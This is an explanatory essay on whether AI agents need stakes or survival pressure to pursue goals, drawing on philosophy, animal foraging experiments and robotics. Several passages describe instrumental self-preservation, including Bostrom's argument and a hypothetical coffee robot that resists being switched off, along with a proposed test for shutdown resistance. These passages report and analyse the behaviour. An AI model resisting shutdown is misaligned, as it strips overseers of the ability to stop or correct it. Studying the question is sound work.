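# Whether AI Agents Need Stakes or Survival Pressure to Pursue Assigned Goals such as Betting

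## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions toward some outcome, receives the results and then acts again. People use agents to write software and buy things, and researchers have had them place bets. An agent seems to gain nothing by succeeding and lose nothing by failing, so some writers doubt that it pursues goals the way an animal does. This matters in practice because an agent that only carries out the steps of a task will behave differently from one that looks for ways to win.

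An owner gives an AI agent a bankroll of $1,000 and tells it to grow the money by betting on horse races. The odds depend on how other people bet, so the agent could profit from their systematic errors, which are mistakes bettors repeatedly make in the same direction, such as putting too much money on outsiders. By contrast, when two crows find a patch of berries in a hard winter with enough for only one, the loser goes hungry, and a crow that loses often enough dies. If the agent loses its whole bankroll, which is called ruin, it can place no more bets and its owner has lost $1,000, but the model inside it will continue answering other people's questions exactly as before.

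The agent has an assigned goal, an outcome that someone else sets for it by instruction, reward or programming. The crows have an intrinsic stake, something they stand to gain or lose whatever task anyone sets them. They also live under survival pressure, which means that an agent that does badly stops operating or leaves no copies. Stakes and survival pressure usually go together in nature, but a stake can exist without survival pressure, as when someone plays cards for pocket money.

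### The no-stakes argument

Set out in steps, the argument is short.

1. Animals pursue food because failing to get it costs them something.
2. An AI agent bears no such cost when it fails at its task.
3. So an AI agent acts only on what someone assigns to it.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry uses deception as the main example to argue that evolved creatures have stakes that language models lack. A moth whose wing markings fool predators has no idea what it is doing, but the deception has stakes because its success affects how common the genes behind it become. A language model that misleads a user has nothing comparable at stake after release, since its future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. Boudry concludes that evolved creatures and digital systems have "goals" in two quite different senses, and that models which nobody asks anything will "just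 sit there impassively until the end of time".

Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, reaches the second premise by asking what training selects for. Selection, the process that keeps or copies some variants and drops others, acts on whole organisms in nature. In machine learning it acts on parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), designs and training procedures, and it keeps whatever does the task best. It does not select for a system's own persistence. Drexler calls the result "responsive agency", meaning that the system applies its intelligence when someone prompts it or gives it a role. But Drexler also explicitly grants that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways.

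The conclusion could mean either that the agent does not start until someone gives it a task, or that, once started, it takes only the steps the task mentions. If the betting agent sits idle until its owner writes to it, and then works through ten years of race results the owner never mentioned, it has waited for an assignment, as Drexler would expect, but has gone well beyond the assignment's wording. The premises also don't establish the conclusion on either reading. Premise 1 gives a cause of goal pursuit in animals, but the conclusion follows only if nothing else could cause it in a machine, which neither premise states.

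### Three questions in one

Anyone who accepts the argument as it stands has given a single answer to three questions:

- Can an agent pursue a goal at all if it has nothing of its own at stake?
- Does the goal alone produce strategies that nobody mentioned?
- Does the goal make the agent care about its own continuation?

The questions about strategies and continuation depend on a distinction between ends and means. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental strategy is a course of action that an agent takes only because it helps to reach another goal. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives a test for people, which is to keep asking "Why?" until the answers stop. They stop at things like food, comfort and survival, because nobody is supposed to need a further reason for wanting those. It is less clear where they would stop for the betting agent, because growing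 the bankroll might be its final goal or its means of following instructions.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) says that most present-day agents are given their goals but have some freedom in how they pursue them. In its example, an agent asked to buy a film ticket for a given evening might, without further prompting, check local schedules, read reviews, weigh what it knows of the user's tastes and then pay. Studying rival bettors would be the same general kind of strategy, but it is further from the instruction. Nearly any description of buying a ticket includes checking the schedule, whereas "make this grow" does not hint that other bettors are worth studying.

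Continuing to operate can be part of an agent's strategy for reaching a goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent may place no final value on its survival and still have an instrumental reason to stay in operation, because it can do more for a future goal if it is still around. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of a robot whose plan for fetching coffee includes acquiring beans, operating the espresso machine and resisting attempts to switch it off before the coffee arrives. Drexler accepts this reasoning, but only for systems that act on final goals and do not merely reason about them. A betting agent that stakes small sums to avoid ruin is protecting its bankroll, which should not be confused with protecting itself, since it may be completely indifferent to being deleted afterwards.

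### What "need" can mean

The word "need" is also ambiguous. It could mean that having stakes is part of what it is to have a goal, as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. A system with nothing to lose would then have no goals, however cleverly it behaved. Some philosophers come close to this view when they say that only self-maintaining beings have goals. "Need" could also mean that stakes cause a system to act, so that it would do nothing without them. Or it could mean only that stakes make a system try harder at a goal it would pursue anyway.

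These claims can be true or false separately. Someone might hold that a betting agent has a real goal and acts on it, and still expect it to study the form book more thoroughly under a threat of deletion. The question of whether pressure makes an agent try harder is recent. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) calls everyday talk of what watches and phones "think" harmless, because nobody takes it seriously enough "to tell the mail server to try harder". One can type that instruction to a language-model agent and measure what happens.

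### The functional account of goals

Whether having a goal requires having stakes depends on how "goal" is defined. On the functional account, a system has a goal if it adjusts its behaviour to circumstances so as to bring about a particular outcome. Dennett's "intentional stance" is one version of this account. An observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This works well for a chess computer, which can be expected not to take a knight if it "knows" that it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs and desires.

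An obvious objection is that this would count everything as having goals. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which one could say stays put because it wants above all to remain at the centre of the civilised world. He replies that this description predicts nothing about the lectern that the observer did not already know. There is slightly more reason to describe a thermostat this way, though it hardly has beliefs about heat, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank. If an engineer gives the thermostat several ways of detecting cold, and lets it choose its fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable dealer, its internal states become steadily harder to interpret as being about anything but the temperature of the room.

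Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make the idea exact: agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way otherwise. The chance of cheese if it heads right is

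0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

against 0.30 if it heads left. Swap the two cheese probabilities and the figures change places, so a mouse that has learned of the swap and is after cheese will now head left. That change of direction is the evidence of a goal. A thermostat fails the test by itself: wire it to a heater that now cools, and it carries on as before. Its designers, had they known, would have built it differently, and so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that made it as an agent. Simple agents, they suggest, often get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

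This account doesn't mention stakes, so anyone who thinks stakes are part of the meaning of "goal" has to say that it describes something less than a goal. Some critics would support them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of functionalism. The first considers only dispositions to think and behave, and on that view language agents can have beliefs and desires. On the second, stricter view they may not, because their internal workings are so unlike a human brain. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and denies that goal-directedness can be an objective measure of anything; a goal attribution reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. Dennett would answer that we are free to choose a stance, but whether it succeeds is a matter of fact. For someone who wants to know whether a betting agent will start studying its rivals, a good fit is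 most of what matters. It would not satisfy Boudry, who objects that behaviour can look goal-directed with no one's interests behind it.

### How a language-model agent gets a goal

Before anyone assigns a model a task, training adjusts its parameters to reduce errors at predicting text, answering questions and following instructions. Much of that text describes people pursuing goals, and Drexler thinks models learn goal-directed patterns from it and reproduce them when they fit the context. Some models also learn by reinforcement, in which a reward function written by the designers scores their results. Drexler notes that learning to win a game this way does not teach a system to "want" to play often, or at all. Training prepares a model to take up many tasks but does not yet assign it the bankroll task.

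An agent's instructions supply its goal as text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. Each piece of text sent to the model has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. From most weight to least, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. In a betting agent built the same way, a developer's rule against staking more than $20 a race would outrank the owner's request to put everything on the favourite.

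The program then sends the model its instructions and a list of tools, here perhaps one that fetches past results and another that places bets. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the earlier text and sends all of it back. This loop repeats until the model writes a final message. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, but each result becomes part of the next input, so a run of losing bets can change the next bet, whereas the rewired thermostat could not respond to past results in this way.

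In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) reduces all this to one line: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Willison deliberately left out the words "set by a user" because one model can already set the goal for another. The post adds that humans form their own goals and AI agents do not. Boudry's picture of the idle machine fits this design because the loop doesn't start until a message arrives, but it doesn't cover what happens between that message and the final one.

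### What would count as evidence

One can test whether an agent pursues a goal without stakes by changing its circumstances, as with the mouse, and seeing whether its behaviour adapts to the change. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because an agent can pursue a goal and still fail. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had a language model move through small grids toward a target square. They also trained a second program to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where the model represented itself and the target. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the reconstructed one, so the model was often heading for the target but had the wrong positions. Similarly, a betting agent that loses money may be trying to win but estimating the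 chances poorly.

For strategies, Ward and colleagues propose a different test, which asks whether the agent would still take a step if the step's effect were certain to happen anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow if she would stop once their growth was guaranteed. Similarly, a betting agent that studies its rivals in order to exploit them should stop when they bet at random, since there is then no systematic error to find. Arghal and colleagues ran a similar test in which a model could pick up a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the door was removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. This is good evidence that the model treated the key as a means, though the remaining pickups need another explanation, which the researchers tentatively suggest is the association of keys with progress in games. The result is not evidence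 that the model devised the strategy itself, because the prompt had explained that the key opens the door. For a fair test of the betting agent, the prompt must not mention rivals, and even then the agent may study them because betting manuals in its training data recommend it.

To test whether an agent tries to keep running only to complete its task, we can look at a case where its survival makes no difference to the task. If the coffee robot knows that another machine will bring the coffee and still resists being switched off, its task doesn't explain the resistance.

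If "need" means that a system won't act without stakes, a single agent that works at its task with nothing to lose would refute the claim. If it means that stakes make an agent work harder, testing the claim requires comparing the same agent on the same races with and without something to lose. A threat such as "win or we delete you" can easily confound this comparison, because the agent also learns from it how much its owner cares about winning and might work harder for that reason alone. Neither kind of experiment can settle whether stakes are part of the meaning of "goal", because the two sides could agree on everything the agent does and still disagree about whether to call it pursuing a goal.

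## Animals competing for food

The no-stakes argument starts from the claim that animals pursue food because failing to get it harms them. This claim could be about the past or the present. In the past, animals that tried hard to find food left more offspring than animals that made little effort, so today's animals descend mostly from the ones that tried hard. In the present, a crow looks for food on a particular morning because it is hungry and remembers where the berries were. In *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, Houston and Rosenström (2023) call evolutionary explanations "ultimate" and explanations based on how an animal makes its decisions "proximate".

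The crow eats berries because it wants them, not because it is trying to leave offspring. Food is therefore close to a final goal for the crow, even though evolution favoured that goal only because eating led to offspring. In wild animals, what evolution favoured and what the animal wants nearly always lead to the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell how much the stake affects any single act. Neuroscientists have separated hunger from the need for food in mice.

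### Hunger without need, and need without hunger

A small group of cells deep in the mouse brain, the AgRP neurons, becomes more active as a mouse goes without food. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment on mice genetically altered so that light would switch these neurons on. The researchers put mice that had always had unlimited food in a chamber with none, shone light on the neurons for an hour, turned it off and then offered a meal. The mice ate almost as much as mice that had fasted overnight. They did this on the first trial, so they had not learned the response. Even one minute of light raised the amount they ate from 0.14 to 0.34 grams.

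The mice would also press a lever for food when each pellet took more presses than the one before, a test that well-fed mice normally give up on quickly. After an hour of light, and with the light now off, they pressed the food lever 223 times on average, compared with 28 times for a lever that delivered nothing. In a naturally hungry mouse, these neurons also fall quiet within seconds of the sight or smell of food, often before the first bite, so the animal keeps eating because of a lasting effect of their earlier activity.

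Animals can also fail to eat when their survival depends on it. In 2005 several laboratories destroyed the AgRP neurons of adult mice, and *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance* reports that the mice ate so little that they could starve. *Regulation of substrate utilization and adiposity by Agrp neurons* reports that mice fed through a stomach tube survived the same damage and kept gaining weight, so the damage had not left them too ill to live on food. The mice without tubes had lost the mechanism that normally turns a need for food into eating, so the threat of starvation did not make them eat enough.

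As a defender of the argument can point out, the light only imitates a real shortage. In nature, need and effort go together because hormones signal the state of the body's reserves to these neurons. But the need affects the mouse's actions indirectly, through a signal, and the mouse acts just as hard when the signal is false. The experiments leave open whether a system that never evolved could have anything that works as well as hunger, because the circuit that Chen and colleagues switched on is itself a product of natural selection.

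### How the danger of starving changes a choice

Survival pressure should affect which food an animal chooses as well as whether it looks for any. Suppose a small bird in winter needs 10 units of food by dusk to live through the night and gains nothing from eating more. On a bad day, it can choose between a guaranteed 8 units and an even chance of 4 or 12. On a good day, it can choose between a guaranteed 12 units and an even chance of 8 or 16.

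| Option | Average food | Chance of surviving the night |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Even chance of 4 or 12 | 8 | 1/2 |
| Sure 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Even chance of 8 or 16 | 12 | 1/2 |

To survive, a bird should gamble on the bad day and play safe on the good one, whereas a bird that cared only about its average intake would have no preference on either day. Biologists call foraging "risk-sensitive" when an animal's choices depend on how much the returns vary as well as on their average. "Risk" here means variability, not danger from predators.

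The general version is the energy budget rule, which dates from 1981. If a bird's total for the day is the sum of many small finds, it will roughly follow a normal distribution, and then

chance of survival = Φ((expected reserves at dusk − reserves needed) / spread),

where the spread is the standard deviation of the total and Φ is a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. A bird that expects 8 and needs 10 has about a 2% chance with a spread of 1 and about a 31% chance with a spread of 4. If it expects 12, the same two spreads give it about 98% and 69%. So the bird should prefer variety when it expects to fall short and avoid it when it expects to have enough.

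A second threshold complicates the pattern. Suppose the bird needs 10 units to survive and 15 to breed as well, and that survival is worth 5 and survival with breeding 7, the values Houston and Rosenström use in their illustration. A sure 13 is then worth 5. An even chance of 11 or 15 is worth 6, because the bird always survives and breeds half the time, but an even chance of 7 or 19 is worth only 3.5. The moderately variable option is best, and rufous hummingbirds have preferred such options in experiments.

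A program that loses nothing by failing would still rank the four options in the table exactly as the bird should if it were told to have at least 10 units by dusk, with no credit for more. If it were told instead to make its average as high as possible, it would have no reason to prefer either option in each pair. Survival pressure matters here because it defines success, which an owner can also do with an instruction.

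### What real foragers do

Caraco tested the idea on four dark-eyed juncos, which are small North American songbirds, in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (1981). A junco in the aviary needed 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight, and at nine in the morning it still needed 602. Caraco then removed the food for a while and afterwards fed the bird at a fixed rate. A bird that waited one hour and then received 120 seeds an hour would get 900 by lights-out, more than it needed, but one that waited four hours and then received 60 an hour would get only 270.

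The birds chose between two feeding stations that gave the same average number of seeds, such as one that always gave 4 and one that gave either none or 8. They first made 24 forced visits to learn what each station offered, and then had 25 free choices. When they could expect plenty of food, they significantly preferred the constant station in 26 of 34 experiments and the variable one in 2. When they could expect a shortage, they preferred the variable station in 19 of 20. Two of the birds went through both conditions and reversed their preference, so differences in boldness between birds do not explain the result.

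*Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) identifies a flaw in the method. To hold each bird to its planned budget, Caraco made it wait longer after a large reward than after a small one, so the variable station varied the delay as well as the number of seeds. In the paper's review of 59 studies, animals always preferred variable delays, which could account for some of the apparent gambling. The waiting times also held intake per hour constant, so good luck at the variable station could not have saved a bird from its shortage. The juncos still gambled, as one would expect if they were following a mechanism that had evolved where gambling could help.

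Caraco and colleagues repeated the test in 1990 with yellow-eyed juncos and changed the temperature instead of the feeding rate, since a cold bird burns more energy. The birds chose between 4 seeds every time and an even chance of 1 or 7. They preferred the gamble at 1°C and the fixed 4 seeds at 19°C. This is better evidence than the 1981 result, because the seeds and their timing were the same in both conditions.

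But later experiments mostly failed to find the switch. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 review that found it in only 10 of 35 studies, and they conclude that the data do not match the rule. They allow that some experimenters may have derived the wrong prediction, since animals evolved in places far more complicated than a cage. *On the origin of risk sensitivity* (2015) offers a more gradual rule that predicts the switch only when a forager is near its survival threshold, because farther away neither option changes its chances of survival by much. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable patches when the next patch was close. When it was far away, which made conditions poorer, they were indifferent to variable patches rather than preferring them.

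The order of choices is also a problem for the rule. A bird that gambles because it expects to fall short, and loses, is even further short and should gamble again. Monkeys and people often leave a variable option after a bad result instead. Kacelnik and Bateson describe an explanation that doesn't involve survival, in which animals remember large quantities less precisely than small ones. This blurs the memory of a variable option unevenly, so a typical recollection of it falls below its true average. An animal comparing recollections would therefore tend to avoid variable amounts of food and, because shorter waits are better, favour variable delays. The model fits those two broad findings well, but it doesn't explain why a bird's energy budget should matter, which is the one thing the survival account does explain.

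Houston and Rosenström do not arrive at a simple general theory. For the no-stakes argument, the mixed record matters more than the choice of theory, because these animals' lives are at stake. Natural selection has made them reliable at looking for food, but not at choosing the food sources that would best keep them alive.

### Using rivals

Animals also get food by paying attention to other animals, which is the closest natural counterpart to a bettor studying other bettors. *Utilizing social foraging as a framework to study decisions in groups* (Garg, Deng and Mobbs, 2026) describes the producer-scrounger game, a standard model in which producers search for food and scroungers wait for another animal to find it and then join in. How much food an animal gets from either tactic depends on how many others are using it.

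In a hypothetical flock of ten, each producer finds a patch of 20 seeds every round, eats 10 before the scroungers arrive, and shares the other 10 equally with all of them.

| Scroungers | Producers | Seeds per producer | Seeds per scrounger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 7 | 3 | 11.3 | 3.8 |

Scrounging yields a lot of food when it is rare and little when it is common, so birds that switch toward whichever tactic gets them more food will end up with a mixture of roughly four scroungers and six producers. The birds don't need to work out this mixture, as long as each can notice when it is getting less food than it could.

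Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017), in *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, studied scrounging among great tits in a wood near Oxford. They put out boxes of mealworms with a sliding door that closed one second after a bird left, which let another bird scrounge a worm without opening the door itself. In the first winter, about a third of successful visits were scrounging. The birds fell into two groups, one that scrounged on about 27% of its visits and another that did so on about 86%, and individuals kept much the same habits over three years. Larger local populations had proportionally more scroungers. Birds that were slow to learn to open the door were also more likely to scrounge, so the tactic depended partly on ability and the number of birds nearby, not just on how much a bird wanted food.

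Some animals learn from a rival's success without taking its food. In *A four-questions perspective on public information use in sticklebacks (Gasterosteidae)*, Webster, Chouinard-Thuly and colleagues (2019) let a fish watch two groups of its own species feeding, one of which received three times as much food as the other. The fish could see the groups' movements but not the food. The researchers then screened off both groups and released the watching fish. Ninespine sticklebacks tended to go to the side where the better-fed group had been, but threespine sticklebacks showed no preference. All the fish had gone 24 hours without food. The two species often live in the same water and even shoal together, and they did equally well in the other kinds of learning the researchers tested.

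Both species were hungry and could have used the information, but only the ninespines did, so stakes alone don't explain the strategy. Ninespines raised alone used it too, which suggests that the ability is largely inherited. Pigs, however, can learn a similar strategy within an experiment. *Ability of Laying Hens to Distinguish Between Companions According to Their Success* describes a study by Held and colleagues in which a large pig searched an arena with a smaller one that knew where the food was. Over repeated trials, the large pigs stopped searching at random, followed the smaller ones and pushed them aside at the food.

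Scroungers and copiers profit from their rivals' successes, but a betting agent would have to profit from its rivals' mistakes, so crowding is a closer parallel. Suppose one patch yields 60 seeds an hour and another yields 40. If six of ten birds feed at the first and four at the second, each gets 10 seeds an hour. Biologists call this the ideal free distribution. If eight birds crowd into the richer patch, they get 7.5 each, and the two at the poorer patch get 20 each. Betting odds reward those who back neglected horses in a similar way. Garg and colleagues note that foragers with poor information stray from the ideal distribution, and any bird that notices the underused patch can then get more food.

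### Drexler's contrast with machine learning

*The Resource Frame* traces the difference between hungry animals and machines to how evolution and training treat failure. An organism that dies young contributes nothing further to later generations. Training does not discard a model that answers badly, but uses the size and direction of its error to adjust the same parameters, so failures add information. Every living animal also descends from ancestors that all kept themselves alive long enough to reproduce. A model needs no such history, since engineers can store, copy or start it when they want.

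Drexler concludes that several things an organism must do are optional for an AI system, including reproducing, repairing itself, continuing through time and acting without being asked. Goal-directedness organises everything else in animals because every ability had to serve survival and reproduction, whereas in models it is a set of learned patterns. Drexler bases the idea of "responsive agency" on this reasoning.

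The essay compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, since people keep the models that are useful and pleasing to them. The comparison supports the view that training does not aim at self-preservation, but it also shows how hard an animal can work for ends that people chose. Breeders favoured sheepdogs that herded well, and the dogs now herd eagerly even though they don't eat the sheep and often get no reward except more herding. The parallel is imperfect because breeders redirected drives that dogs had inherited from wolves, and models have no such ancestors.

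Drexler writes that language models "echo the biological ancestry of their training data", because the people who wrote the text wanted to stay alive and get ahead. He calls this the mimicry channel. Through it, a model can write and act like someone determined to win, without an evolutionary history that made winning matter. Drexler thinks such patterns are easier to change than an animal's drives. They are one source of what he calls "contingent agency", meaning goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour that arises from particular design choices. Other sources include reinforcement learning and designs that keep a goal in place over time.

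Drexler makes a strong case about the drives AI systems have by default. If nobody trained a system to keep itself running, there is little reason to assume that it has a basic drive to do so. But this does not imply that the system will pursue an assigned goal feebly, because selecting for task performance also selects against half-hearted attempts wherever they score worse. Like the mouse, the model may act on dispositions shaped by past pressure even when that pressure is absent. The two were shaped to do different things, since the model was selected for doing tasks well and the mouse's ancestors for surviving and breeding.

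### Boudry's two kinds of goal

Boudry, drawing on Drexler, distinguishes the two senses of "goal". He describes the goals of evolved creatures as bundles of "non-negotiable, context-invariant drives", tied to a sense of self and a deep impulse to preserve it, whereas those of digital systems are narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. Boudry developed the distinction in a dispute over whether AI systems will evolve by natural selection.

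On this account, the program lacks a "locus of interest", which in evolved creatures lies ultimately in the genes. This is a reasonable account of who benefits from a behaviour, but a poor guide to what motivates the animal. A well-fed mouse that presses a lever 223 times because of a laser is plainly after food, even though the behaviour does its genes no good.

The animal evidence also fits badly with "context-invariant". Juncos reversed their preference with the temperature. According to Houston and Rosenström, rhesus macaques repeatedly gamble in laboratory tasks but avoid variable options when they forage in a large enclosure. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, switching on a mouse's thirst neurons made it drink heavily if water was there, but an hour of stimulation that ended before the water arrived had no effect. Boudry could answer that only the means vary and correctly point out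 that an animal never stops needing food and water, but its drive to get them comes and goes with circumstances, sometimes within seconds.

An animal's hunger and an agent's assigned goal differ in when they start and how long they last. A crow gets hungry again the next day without prompting, but a betting agent's goal ends with its task unless someone has built the agent to continue. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay objected that agents already pursue goals for an hour or so and that this span is growing fast. The objection is a good one, because a longer span narrows the difference in duration without giving the agent any stake.

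How well a goal guides action while it lasts depends on whether the system can track its progress, find options and change course when the facts change. Threespine sticklebacks have an evolved drive to find food and need it to survive, yet they still fail to use some useful information about where it is. An agent with a short-lived goal and no interests could notice and use that information if it had the ability and something directed it toward the food. The fact that its goal came from an instruction is not enough to show that the goal is weaker, since the history of a drive does not predict behaviour very well even in animals.

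## Machines built to need energy or repair

Boudry objects that nobody's interests lie behind what a machine does. Philosophers and roboticists of the enactive school, who explain minds by starting from living bodies, have tried to work out what a machine would need in order to have interests. They hold that a system has its own goals only if it must keep producing itself and could fail to do so. This is the strongest case for the claim that goals require stakes, because it gives a reason for making stakes part of what having a goal means. This view would also allow some machines to have goals, though not the betting agent.

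### Why a torpedo has no goals of its own

The argument goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared animals with a target-seeking torpedo. Both sense a target and correct their course toward it. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) recounts Jonas's view that a feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, but that for an organism "to be going is its very existence". An organism that stops taking in matter and energy soon stops being an organism. Jonas thought that because an organism can cease to exist in this way, it has a concern to carry on, which a torpedo in storage lacks, and other things matter to it as help or threat.

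*How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) defines a system as autonomous if its processes generate and sustain it as a distinct thing under precarious conditions. Such a system keeps rebuilding the parts that carry out its activity. In a living cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, which stops the reacting chemicals from drifting apart. The conditions are precarious in that each process would run down without the others. The parts of a cell decay once they are separated, whereas a mechanic can take an engine apart, store the pieces for a year and reassemble it.

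Self-maintenance by itself gives an organism only one standard, being alive or not. Di Paolo therefore added a second requirement, adaptivity, the ability to detect a drift toward the limits of survival and reverse it. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) gives the example of a bacterium that moves toward compounds it can digest and away from ones that interfere with its metabolism. The philosopher Evan Thompson used these ideas to connect life to mind. In his account, self-maintenance produces an individual, adaptivity gives that individual a world in which things are better or worse for it, and making sense of such a world is already cognition.

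A betting agent's losses do not threaten its survival, because they leave its underlying model unchanged. Froese and Ziemke make the same point about robots, which remain the same systems when their power runs out. Macrine's *Beyond the Engine* (2026) describes language models as "devoid of any intrinsic stake in their own operational survival".

Kiverstein and colleagues think that an organism relies largely on its needs to find the few facts relevant to its situation without searching through everything it knows. If they are right, an agent without needs might never notice that other bettors' habits are worth studying. But an assigned goal also makes some facts more relevant than others. For an agent that has to grow a bankroll, a fact matters if it changes a horse's chances or the odds, and researchers can test whether the agent finds such facts.

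Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that strict logic does not establish their central claim, that a meaningful perspective depends on precarious existence. They ask readers to judge the claim by how well it holds a wider theory together. That is reasonable, but it means a reader can accept everything they say about cells and torpedoes and still use "goal" more broadly than they do.

### Di Paolo's simulated robots

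Di Paolo and Iizuka explored the argument with evolutionary robotics, in which a computer scores many robot controllers on a task, copies the best ones with small changes and repeats the process. Controllers that do badly leave no copies, which is a simple form of survival pressure. This pressure can achieve surprisingly little. In an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey, a robot had to find a target it could not see from a distance. A light stood next to the target in half the trials and far from it in the other half, so a robot that went to the light first could learn which arrangement it was in.

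When the score counted only how often robots found the target, none evolved to use the light. They settled on fixed habits such as always moving left, which worked half the time. The researchers then gave early generations extra credit for approaching the light and later withdrew it. This time, robots that learned from the light did evolve. A clear goal and pressure to survive did not produce the useful strategy until the designers rewarded the first step toward it. An agent that can reason about the light might not need that help, since it does not have to wait for a useful variation to arise by chance.

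Di Paolo and Iizuka present their first model as an example of what not to do. A simulated robot moved left and right to catch falling shapes. An outside signal told it whether to catch circles and avoid diamonds or the reverse, and the best robots did both with success rates above 85%. The researchers then added a small oscillating circuit to produce the signal, which depended on where the circuit was in its cycle when a shape came into view. The robot now caught circles on some occasions and avoided them on others. Di Paolo and Iizuka deny that it was setting its own goals, although in a loose sense it was. They argue that the circuit could just as well have been in another room, sending its instructions by remote control.

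Their second model has no part that issues instructions. A wheeled robot can approach either of two lights, A and B. The designers set two ranges for the activity of its artificial neurons, one for each light. Whenever the activity leaves both ranges, the connections between neurons change until it returns to one of them. The designers used artificial evolution to select robots that stayed in range A while approaching light A and in range B while approaching light B.

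With both lights on, the robot always went to one of them. In one series of 100 trials, it chose B for about the first 25, then A for about 35, and then switched again. To measure how committed it was, the researchers stopped the series at various points and tested the lights in other positions. In the middle of a streak, the robot went to its preferred light almost wherever they put it, even when the other light was directly in front. Around a switch, its choice depended on where the lights were.

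Di Paolo and Iizuka say this robot comes closer to autonomy but does not reach it. The designers fixed the two ranges, selection created the link between the lights and the robot's internal state, and its body and wiring were never at risk of falling apart. Those shortcomings make the robot a useful case for asking whether goal pursuit needs stakes, because it kept to a target, ignored distractions and later changed target with nothing to lose.

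### Robots that could come to harm

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but leave open "whose goals?" Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, illustrates the worry with a machine that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten. Man and Damasio propose giving a machine the "meta-goal" of self-preservation alongside whatever else it does. It would regulate its internal condition as a body regulates its temperature, a process biologists call homeostasis.

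Man and Damasio propose using soft robotics for the body. Engineers have built flexible electronic skins that detect and locate damage, and soft materials that heal themselves. A robot with such a body could register a tear as a change in its own condition and act on it, whereas a dog recogniser has no information about its own condition. Man and Damasio predict that machines built on these principles would have equivalents of feelings and would work better across a range of environments. Their 2019 article proposes such machines but does not report a finished robot.

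*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) used software to test a version of the prediction about performance. Its neural network learned to recognise handwritten digits. Some digits excited the network and others inhibited it, which changed its learning rate (how much it adjusts after each example). The researchers let the correct labels change over time, as if sevens gradually began to count as threes. The networks with needs adapted better than conventional ones, and their advantage was largest when the labels changed fastest. They also did better when the pace of change varied.

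This experiment is the most direct evidence that something like a need can improve performance, and it could matter for betting, where a pattern that was profitable last year may stop being profitable. But the need works by changing the learning rate, and a designer can make the learning rate flexible without making the network vulnerable. To show that vulnerability itself helps, researchers would have to compare these networks with others that adjust their learning rate just as readily but have nothing at risk. The experiment also supports the claim that agents need stakes only in the weaker sense that stakes improve performance at a task, since conventional networks learn to recognise digits too.

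### Mortal agents and artificial hunger

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning terms to describe agents that can be damaged or die. An agent has sensors, a policy that selects actions, and actuators, such as motors, that carry them out. In the proposed framework, the world can damage these parts, whereas in most simulations it cannot, and an agent that "dies" goes back to the start. A terminal state is one that the agent cannot leave through any action, and a mortal agent is one that can enter such a state and is not reset afterward.

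The paper suggests that such agents should keep their options open by maximising their "empowerment", which measures how much their actions influence what happens next. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states an agent can reach in a given number of steps. A robot that can reach eight states has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. In a terminal state it can reach only one, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore avoid terminal states without a separate instruction to survive.

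Christov-Moore and colleagues report no experiment of their own and rely on other researchers' results. In one study they cite, designers built simulated agents to maximise the variety of their future paths. The agents wandered when they had plenty of energy and went straight to food when their energy ran low. This fits the framework, but it is also a clear case of survival as an instrumental strategy, because the agents had to stay alive to have any future paths.

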